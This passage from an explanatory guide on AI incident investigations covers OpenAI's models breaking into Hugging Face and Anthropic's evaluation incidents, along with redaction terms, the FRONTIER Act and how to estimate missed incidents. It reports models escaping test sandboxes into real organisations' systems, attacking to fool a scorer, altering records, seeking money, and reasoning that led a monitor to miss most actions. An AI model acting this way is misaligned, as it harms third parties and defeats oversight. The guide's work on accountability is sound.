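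If xAI had run Grok this way in July 2025, with all the code that assembles the prompt inside the enclave, the update at 11 p.m. on 7 July would have changed the measurement. Every user's software could have detected the change within minutes, and xAI would have had to publish the new measurement or lose its users. The same setup would have made the 3:15 a.m. prompt edit in May detectable, if the hardware measured the prompt. The measurement would not have covered a prompt loaded afterwards from an ordinary file.

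Users would have known that the code had changed, but not that the change was bad. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* stresses that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless, and that a measurement means little unless people can connect it to source code that someone has audited and can rebuild. If the source is private, the reviewer could rebuild the service under confidentiality and publish the measurement that users should expect. Companies update hosted services often, so the reviewer would need an automated way to keep up.

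Attestation also depends on the hardware. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* shows that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. Intel (2025) replied that it had already excluded physical attacks of this kind from what its technology is meant to resist. That exclusion is reasonable when a customer wants protection from remote hackers or from an employee without access to the machines, but it is less reassuring when the customer is checking the company that owns them. A developer that rents its servers would need the cloud provider's help to cheat, so its attestation is stronger evidence than that of a developer that runs its own data centre.

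## Commissioning an independent investigation

An independent investigator is a person or body outside the company that examines non-public evidence and reports its own findings. Unlike Larkfield's reviewer, who checked a release process during normal operations, an investigator usually arrives after something has gone wrong, when staff are busy with repairs and some records may have disappeared. What the investigator can find and report depends largely on the terms: who selects and pays the investigator, which dates and questions the investigation covers, which records and staff they can reach, what the company can remove from their report, and whether they can publish it.

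In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's handling of the breach shows how much these terms matter. The company investigated the breach itself and invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine part of the evidence.

### From first disclosure to final report

| Date | Publication | What it added |
|---|---|---|
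| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | An intruder had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI's disclosure | The intruder was OpenAI's own models |
| 28 July | OpenAI's first update | The more capable model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release; the models had also used four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | OpenAI's second update; Hugging Face's postmortem | The names of OpenAI's outside investigators; code and system evidence from Hugging Face |
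| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Related activity had begun in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report; METR and Redwood's report | A full chronology; an outside analysis of the models' behaviour |

In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, though it also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, six days after the intrusion had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

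The connection between the two companies' incidents is well supported because each company had part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Either company could have misread its own records, but they are unlikely to have made matching mistakes.

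### Selecting and paying the investigator

OpenAI chose METR and Redwood itself, which let the investigation start quickly. The parties agreed terms on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, and three investigators started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. A public body would probably have taken longer, and the California office that receives incident reports has no clear power to demand logs. A company may also be more open with investigators it already trusts, but that trust may lead readers to suspect it of choosing someone lenient.

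The company could instead let the injured party choose, or at least approve, one of the investigators. Hugging Face had a strong interest in finding out what had happened to its systems. It wasn't neutral either, since OpenAI had by then let it join a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's models. But the public would have found it harder to dismiss an investigator whom both companies had accepted.

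METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. According to 凤凰网's article *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, and valued that use at about $400,000.

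An unpaid investigator doesn't depend on the company for future fees but still needs its invitation. METR wrote that it didn't want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Any leniency is therefore more likely to be in the report's emphasis and omissions than in its facts. If a regulator or insurer appointed the investigator, the company's goodwill would matter less, but the investigator would need a legal right to see the records.

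### Dates and questions

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how far they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed.

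They also agreed that METR and Redwood would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. The investigation would not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

There are good reasons to start with a narrow scope. The Decoder reports METR's view that a limited first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. Three people who expected to have two days also could not have answered every question. The dates were suitable for investigating how the models got into Hugging Face, since OpenAI chose 13 July as the day of the last meaningful attack.

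They didn't suit the question of why nobody had stopped the models earlier. OpenAI's report describes several warnings before the breach:

- **26 May:** around this date, an internal team noticed models communicating with each other and using the internet in ways OpenAI hadn't allowed.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation, but the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
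- **5 July:** after a service failed, staff found that models had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.

The May warning fell outside the period METR investigated. The June warning fell within it but was out of scope because METR had agreed not to assess safeguards. Someone who knew only the dates might wrongly assume that METR had examined the decision not to stop the evaluation on 27 June. A report therefore has to state both the dates it covers and the questions it excludes, as METR's does.

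OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also wrote that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the models' message exchange or its significance. But the staff who handled the June alert had already connected the alert with that exchange, and it is unclear why the information didn't reach anyone who would act on it. That failure may be a root cause of the breach, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate it.

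Evidence from before 6 July may still exist. METR saw only one transcript from that period and none of the messages the models had exchanged in the ten days before that date. OpenAI told METR that switching to a new copy of the service had erased the messages. But OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old copy's storage on 5 July. If the messages are still there, a second investigation could read them.

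### Access to records and staff

The Decoder has summarized what METR thinks a thorough investigation of this kind needs, and that summary is a useful standard for judging what METR and Redwood received.

| A thorough investigation needs | METR and Redwood received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which accounted for about 5% of the activity's participants |
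| Complete transcripts of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had cut off access to the research prototype that accounted for the other roughly 95%, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution after a breach, but it meant METR couldn't test its explanations by rerunning the prototype under different conditions.

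Investigators should check whether they have been given all the relevant records. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts of the models' actions and written reasoning, then about 200 more that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR suspected that this selection was incomplete, so it drew a random sample of the models' messages. It found 15 about the attack but could match only three of them to a transcript it had been given. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts it had provided captured roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

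OpenAI then ran a simple search that METR could understand and assess, and provided the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR drew 100 random messages and found the likely author of 99. With one miss in 100, the calculation used for Larkfield's releases gives 95% confidence that the missing authors wrote no more than about 4.7% of the messages. If METR matched messages to authors correctly, this supports its statement that the models in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR put the share of activity it could read at a little over 90%.

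METR could do this because it had a separate list of messages to compare with the transcripts, just as Larkfield's reviewer could compare approvals with npm's list of versions. Investigators should ask for such a list at the start. Without one, the company's selection may look complete because nothing in it shows what is missing.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back. The original plan was a single two-day visit, after which METR wrote that it couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August, METR offered to work with the transcripts it had, as long as it could describe their limits, and OpenAI accepted because collecting the rest would take time. OpenAI changed its mind after its own check showed how much was missing. The investigators ultimately spent six days on site over three visits. The report would have been much weaker if the contract had ended after the first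 visit.

Even with better data, METR had to rely heavily on AI to read it. Most transcripts were very long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although it was one of the two models involved in the breach. It made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one early chart, and it often accepted the point of view of the model it was reading about. METR found no case of deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that didn't show what had really happened. A future investigator could reduce the problems with AI analysis by having another company's model read a random subset of the transcripts, if the terms allow it.

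### Two reports and two accounts of motive

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two reports on the day they came out.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Main subject | The events, OpenAI's response and its planned changes | What the models did, and why |
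| Evidence shown | Mostly prose, with a timeline at the end | Excerpts from the models' reasoning and messages, charts and methods |
| Outside check | CrowdStrike, a security company, validated "key findings" | Statements about OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope |

METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before the two reports were published together, and confirming the company's claims wasn't part of its job, so the shared timing doesn't imply that METR endorsed OpenAI's report. OpenAI used METR's findings in its own analysis, so where the reports agree about the models' behaviour, they are not two independent confirmations. CrowdStrike's role is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote that its technical experts, including CrowdStrike, were assisting the company's lawyers, an arrangement that companies often use to keep an expert's findings confidential.

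The outside investigators' most important contribution was a different explanation of why the models broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had written that the models did it "to obtain test solutions" from Hugging Face's database. METR and Redwood concluded that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The models wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way.

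This changes which repairs would help. A company that accepted the first explanation might guard the answers more carefully, even though the models no longer needed them. If it accepted the second, it should also examine the tasks. The designers of the test estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and METR found that impossible tasks led models to look for ways to cheat.

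OpenAI didn't fully adopt this explanation. Its August account of the intrusion still said the models had expected Hugging Face to host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. The accounts are compatible if different models had different motives, and METR called the scorer only the primary motive. METR's version is better supported because it cites the models' written reasoning from those days. It is still an inference, since that reasoning may be incomplete and AI did much of the reading. Outsiders can check it only against the excerpts that OpenAI allowed METR to publish.

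The investigators also reported that when the models wrote about altering their records, the models were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, though METR's searches could have missed rarer exceptions. This matters to whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach.

Forlini's main complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published the prompt it gave the models. The test comes with standard prompts, which a company can use as they are or rewrite, and OpenAI didn't answer when Forlini asked which it had done. One of METR's seven questions covered the instructions, but METR only summarised them. It reported that the instructions clearly told each model to use one permitted method and warned that other approaches would fail. The exact wording would help other developers judge whether their own tests carry the same risk.

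Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave out details that attackers could use, but it could have published the prompt, because a general instruction to solve a test is unlikely to help them.

### Redactions and the right to publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. This control can persuade a company to share more, because it can prevent sensitive information from being published by accident. OpenAI did share over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But a company with this control could also remove a finding because it is embarrassing, and readers would have no way to tell.

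METR dealt with this in three ways. It stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In the text, it marked many of the removals and usually gave the reason. Its private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited it to 30, so METR paraphrased others and put them in curly brackets. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI withheld exact wording and some figures about how it trains and runs its models, and that METR didn't think this changed the result.

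OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets. METR wrote that, in response, it had corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Correcting errors is useful, but a company has a strong interest in the tone of a report about its own failure. The investigator could publish the company's comments in an appendix, or at least list the changes that went beyond corrections.

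METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, is another example of how to disclose limits. METR explained that it had read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which conclusions they could work out from the published report and which they have to take on METR's word.

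Documents can also change during a review. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and published separate versions for the drafts of 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. Without separate versions, a reader might apply praise for one draft to the other. The March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument, so METR also assessed material the public couldn't see.

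The right to publish is worth little without a date. OpenAI sent METR four rounds of comments and redactions between 2 and 24 August, and the report came out on the 26th. That was quick for 91 pages, but a less cooperative company could have asked for a fifth round. If Larkfield hired someone to investigate its release of an access key on 6 May, it could agree to terms like these:

> The investigator will examine events from 1 March to 30 June, including who knew about weaknesses in our packaging checks and when. We will provide complete copies of the logs and a separate list of releases to check them against. We may remove only customers' personal data, working passwords and weaknesses we have not yet repaired. The investigator will publish the report by 30 September. We may delay publication once, by up to 30 days. The report will mention any delay, list each type of removal and state whether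 it affected the conclusions.

The period starts two months before the fault so that the investigator can look for earlier warnings. The list of permitted removals is short and doesn't include "confidential information", because a company can apply that phrase to almost any internal document.

### Assessors who work inside the company

METR's first visit to OpenAI shows how hard it is to start an investigation from nothing. An embedded assessor, who works inside a company before anything goes wrong, already knows its systems and staff. They may notice a warning like the one on 27 June while there is still time to act on it.

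In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes and 凤凰网 both report that the team has six members. They have company equipment, office space, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It doesn't pay METR for the work.

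The redaction terms are stricter than OpenAI's were in August. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require removals only in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content, which gives Anthropic a reason not to stretch the categories. The legal category still needs watching, because if a company's lawyers direct its response to an incident, they may be able to claim that much of the evidence is privileged.

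OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | Control over publication |
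|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Publication after rounds of redaction and comments |
| Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | Information in narrow categories set in advance | No veto; METR can criticise redactions |
| OpenAI with four assessors, November 2026 | Confidential information | Independent publication, but OpenAI can request delays |

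Anthropic's terms are better for readers because they limit its reasons for removing something. OpenAI uses several assessors, who may notice different problems, though agreeing a scope for each could leave gaps between them. The importance of OpenAI's power to request delays depends on whether an assessor can refuse and how long OpenAI can ask them to wait. A few weeks to fix a weakness is reasonable, but an open-ended delay could work as a veto.

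Access doesn't guarantee a good investigation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. METR's experience at OpenAI supports this, since the extra transcripts were useful only because METR had worked out how to test whether the set was complete.

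A month before Anthropic announced its terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic could withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges pointed out that some relationships of this kind would count as conflicts of interest under the rules for financial auditors.

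Anthropic's later terms partly address this criticism, because a company has less control over a report it can't veto, but METR still lacks a regulator's authority. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. METR can publish a warning but can't order Anthropic to do anything. It has also worked for both companies, so the public depends heavily on one organisation with limited staff. The arrangement isn't a substitute for a regulator, but it is still worth having because METR can report problems that would otherwise stay private.

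### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the US Department of Commerce, rather than leaving them to invite investigators. The requirement would apply to developers of models above the computing threshold used in the state laws if, over the past three years, they had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

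A verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was managing catastrophic risks adequately. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access. The government and the developer would receive each report at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

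The bill's main advantage over the August investigation is that OpenAI couldn't have narrowed the scope so easily. Verifiers would have to assess governance and risk monitoring, which METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out. After a critical safety incident, the department could order an extra assessment. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as such an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified.

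The redaction terms are also stronger. A developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect specific interests, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and would have to describe and justify each type of redaction. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the department could look at the unredacted report and would have to decide within 30 days. None of the voluntary arrangements lets a public authority make that decision.

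Supporters hope licensing will increase the number of investigators. Policy Gradients argues that a competitive market would attract former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and experts from government safety institutes, who would build track records. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, says models are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control them. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone.

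Competition could also make verifiers lenient, because the developer would still choose whom to hire. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and funding. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to document the problems they find.

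On the other hand, the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad would leave the department that licensed the verifiers almost solely responsible for disciplining careless ones.

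The standard that verifiers would apply is another weakness. The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An investigator can establish from logs whether anyone responded to an alert, but weighing medical or economic benefits against a small chance of mass death is a political judgement, and two honest verifiers could disagree completely.

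Industry has objected to the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime" and requirements to share data. The complaint was about a June draft, but the bill as introduced still requires audits and data sharing. The bill lets developers impose reasonable security rules on verifiers, which should reduce the risk of leaks but may slow the work.

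A shortage of qualified people may be the biggest practical obstacle. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the department had licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. Even if Congress had passed the bill in July 2026, the first assessments might not have been due until 2028. The drafters seem to have expected difficulties, because the bill would require a yearly official report on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

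Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

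## Correcting the record and answering follow-up questions

Investigations often show that part of a company's first account was wrong, as happened with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. By then customers, journalists and officials may have relied on the earlier version, so editing the page isn't enough.

Suppose Larkfield's final report said that nobody had logged in with the leaked access key before the company cancelled it, and marked this as known from the server's log. A month later, Larkfield finds a second log. It could put this note at the top of the report:

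> **Corrected on 10 June.** We wrongly wrote "No login with the key before we cancelled it." The key also worked on a backup server, and its log, which we had not checked, shows one login at 14:37 UTC on 6 May. We found the log on 8 June while replacing that server. Whoever logged in could have read test data from 14 customers. We wrote to all 14 on 9 June.

Readers can use the date of a correction to tell whether they saw the earlier version. If the correction includes the old wording, anyone who quoted the report can see exactly which sentence was wrong without needing a saved copy. If repeating the old wording would do harm because it includes a password or somebody's name, the company can describe it instead.

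When correcting a report, companies most often leave out the evidence that prompted the change. Larkfield wrongly treated one server's log as complete, so a careful reader will ask whether other statements in the report rest on the same log. The company also has to contact the people who relied on the old version, including affected customers, any authority that received a notice, and journalists who repeated the claim, since few of them will read the page again.

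A company should label the note "corrected" if the statement was wrong when published, and "updated" if something has happened since. If the company now reads the same evidence differently, it should say that it has changed its assessment. Many companies write "updated" in all three cases, which makes an error look like a new development.

A long revision may need a second document published beside the original, as METR (2026) did with its review of part of an Anthropic risk report.

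### Anthropic's account of its test incidents

Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during what was supposed to be a simulated hacking exercise. Irregular, a security company that builds such tests, had supplied the exercises.

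Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified the three incidents the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its first account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic wrote that the post reflected its current understanding and promised to update it "if any details change".

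| Date | Anthropic's publication | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | First report | Three incidents, the earliest in April; mainly an operational failure |
| 3 August | Correction to the first report | The name of the evaluation in OpenAI's incident |
| 24 August | Reply to members of Congress | Mention of follow-up experiments |
| 31 August | Post on safety changes | Two problems with the models' behaviour, as well as the operational failure |
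| 9 September | Full assessment | A fourth incident, from January; a different view of the cause; an agreement with METR |
| 10 September | Correction to the assessment | Two details of what the models did |

The 3 August correction gave neither the old name nor the new one. That is harmless for such a small error, but a reader would need a saved copy to see what had changed. The 10 September note was better, because Anthropic stated both what it had written and what was correct. It had written that a harmful file was publicly available for about 90 minutes, when the correct figure was less than an hour, and that one model got into several neighbouring systems, when the model had tried several and entered only one. Both errors had made the incidents look worse than they were. Anthropic's quick report in July had said the file was available for roughly one hour, so the company introduced that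 error in its longer, more careful assessment. It didn't say how it discovered either error.

The largest change was to the stated cause. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in a way its developer didn't want. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it.

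By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It didn't say that this differed from what it had written a month earlier.

On 9 September, Anthropic restated the July claim, explained that it had relied on the models' written reasoning, and admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It also described how researchers had gathered the new evidence, by rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, changing what the models could see and checking whether they acted differently. In reruns of the most serious incident, making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence was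 unambiguous, at which point the model stopped.

The September assessment is a good correction, but a correction also belongs on the July post, which appears to carry only the note of 3 August. Someone who follows an old link will still read that there were three incidents and that the cause was mainly operational. Adding one dated sentence at the top, with a link to the September assessment, would keep Anthropic's promise to update the post. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the July and September accounts together, which helps readers who find the incidents there.

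Anthropic also weakened another July claim. The company had expressed "cautious optimism" partly because its newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real. In the September reruns, that model usually carried on, and Anthropic conceded that its stopping may have been "a lucky outcome". The summary puts this concession in brackets, although it removes much of the support for one of July's most reassuring findings. Other tests suggest that newer models behave better. In a simulated exercise, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved harmfully about 30% of the time.

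Anthropic was still right to publish early, because the affected organisations needed to know within days and the reruns took weeks. It could have avoided most of the later trouble if, in July, it had marked the cause as an estimate or left it out until it had tested the models' apparent beliefs.

METR's agreement covers all four incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to any extension. Counted from the announcement, the eight weeks ended on 4 November, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December.

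Two later publications are easy to mistake for that report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), from 23 October, covers a separate case in which a Claude model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 test runs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. It still gives readers waiting for the incident report a reason for caution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and to list important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

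### How many incidents a search misses

Anthropic's July figure of three incidents counted only those it had found. Many readers probably took it as the total number that had occurred. To estimate that total, they would need to know how good the search was.

Suppose a search catches a share *r* of all incidents and finds *k*. If the true total is *N*, the search should find about *rN*, so *N* is about *k*/*r*. The number still undiscovered is then about

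*k*/*r* − *k* = *k*(1 − *r*)/*r*

| Incidents found (*k*) | Share the search catches (*r*) | Estimated total | Estimated number still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

With the same three incidents, the estimate of what remains differs by a factor of nine, and the true *r* is unknown. The fourth incident shows that the July search found at most three-quarters of the cases, but the share could be lower if others remain undiscovered. One miss doesn't prove that the search was poor, because a search that catches 90% of incidents would still miss at least one of four incidents about a third of the time.

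The formula also doesn't help when a company finds nothing. If *k* is 0, the estimate is 0 for any value of *r*, however poor the search. Readers can therefore learn very little from a report of "we found no incidents" unless the company describes its search.

We can split *r* into two parts, the share of relevant records that the search covers and the share of incidents in those records that it recognises. If a search covers 80% of the records and recognises 90% of the incidents in them, it catches 72% overall. Anthropic's July failure was in coverage, because the AI agent it used to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access missed a set of them. Anthropic found the set in August while putting together transcripts for METR, then scanned it and discovered the fourth incident. OpenAI had learned in a similar way that its first selection for METR was incomplete. Preparing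 records for an outsider seems to be a good way to find gaps in them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

This is much stronger evidence than the July search, mainly because its coverage is much wider. But it is weaker evidence than it may appear that the search recognizes incidents when it comes across them. Even if the search had found all four incidents in a fair test, the calculation used for Larkfield's releases would show with 95% confidence only that it catches more than 47% of cases. At that rate, it could have missed another four or five. The test also wasn't entirely fair, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents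 looked like when it designed the search.

A particular worry is that an AI searching transcripts will miss an incident because the model's written reasoning makes it look harmless. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the most serious incident and found that it would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat them as having no real consequences. When researchers hid that reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. The September search used a different system and did find this incident. But a company that uses AI to search transcripts should report whether the AI could read the model's reasoning, and preferably search both with and without it.

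Anthropic could measure recognition by planting transcripts of simulated incidents among the real ones, as Larkfield's reviewer planted forbidden files. If the search found all 60 transcripts in a varied set, *r* would be at least 95% for incidents of those kinds, and the formula would give an estimate of about 0.2 undiscovered incidents in the records searched. Someone who didn't design the search should write the simulated transcripts.

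The number of records searched is a poor substitute for *r*. The three July incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,501 of those reviewed. This isn't the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it gets the chance, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access, and in many of them the model may never have had it. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would give an even smaller and less meaningful figure.

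The count also depends on the definition. Anthropic's count of four excludes the UK institute's case because it happened in someone else's test. It also excludes milder events. On 31 August the company reported that models had used "various sandboxing misconfigurations" without compromising anything outside the test environment, but it didn't say how many times.

### Casar's letters and Anthropic's answers

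On 10 August, Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic a letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked 17 numbered questions, many with several parts, requested that the company release its logs, and set a deadline of 24 August. Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions.

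The table follows Casar's account of the reply, and the last column comes from Anthropic's own posts.

| What the members asked for | The reply of 24 August, according to Casar | What Anthropic published later |
|---|---|---|
| The logs | Withheld | One transcript, from the most serious incident |
| Whether there were other incidents | Not fully answered | Yes, a fourth |
| How often internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year | Not addressed | No total; some results from searches |
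| Whether anyone had warned of the risk | Not addressed | No clear answer |
| How a model tried to obtain money | Not fully answered | A description of the attempts, which failed |
| Whether tests beyond the transcripts supported the July explanation | Experiments mentioned, results withheld | Results, which undermined the explanation |
| The rules for telling leaders, victims and authorities | Not fully answered | A promise of criteria for publishing findings about model behaviour |
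| What Anthropic still didn't know | Not fully answered | Some open questions, including the root cause of one behaviour |

The letter's best question was about the July explanation. The members noted that Anthropic's evidence seemed to be the models' written reasoning, and that the company's own research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model. They asked whether the company had run any other kind of test. A month later, Anthropic criticized its July post on much the same grounds. The letter may not have caused the change, since the company was already running experiments by the time it replied, but anyone who read the letter in August had good reason to doubt the July explanation.

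Some of the questions were less useful. The members asked when Anthropic found the incidents and contacted the victims, and whether the models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had already published this information. They also asked it to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no company could honestly do. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026) also needs a correction, because it announces the letter to Anthropic but says the members were demanding information from OpenAI.

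Anthropic withheld most of the logs. In July it wrote that it couldn't release more transcripts for the time being because it had to protect the affected organisations. That is fair, since a transcript of a successful attack could help somebody repeat it. But the company had promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week, and it seems to have released it only on 9 September, about five weeks late.

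The missing logs also limited what outsiders could check. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this. In September, Anthropic reported that one set of safeguards would have blocked all three incidents, a second would have blocked two, and the monitor that could be persuaded would have missed the worst incident. The original statement may have been true of the first set, but the September report is more useful to customers who have only the second set.

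Casar's second letter repeated an error that Anthropic had not yet corrected. He wrote that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, which matched everything Anthropic had published. A week later, the company announced the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months until Anthropic found it in August. If Anthropic already knew about this incident when it replied to Casar, it should have told him that the count was under review, even if it couldn't yet describe the case.

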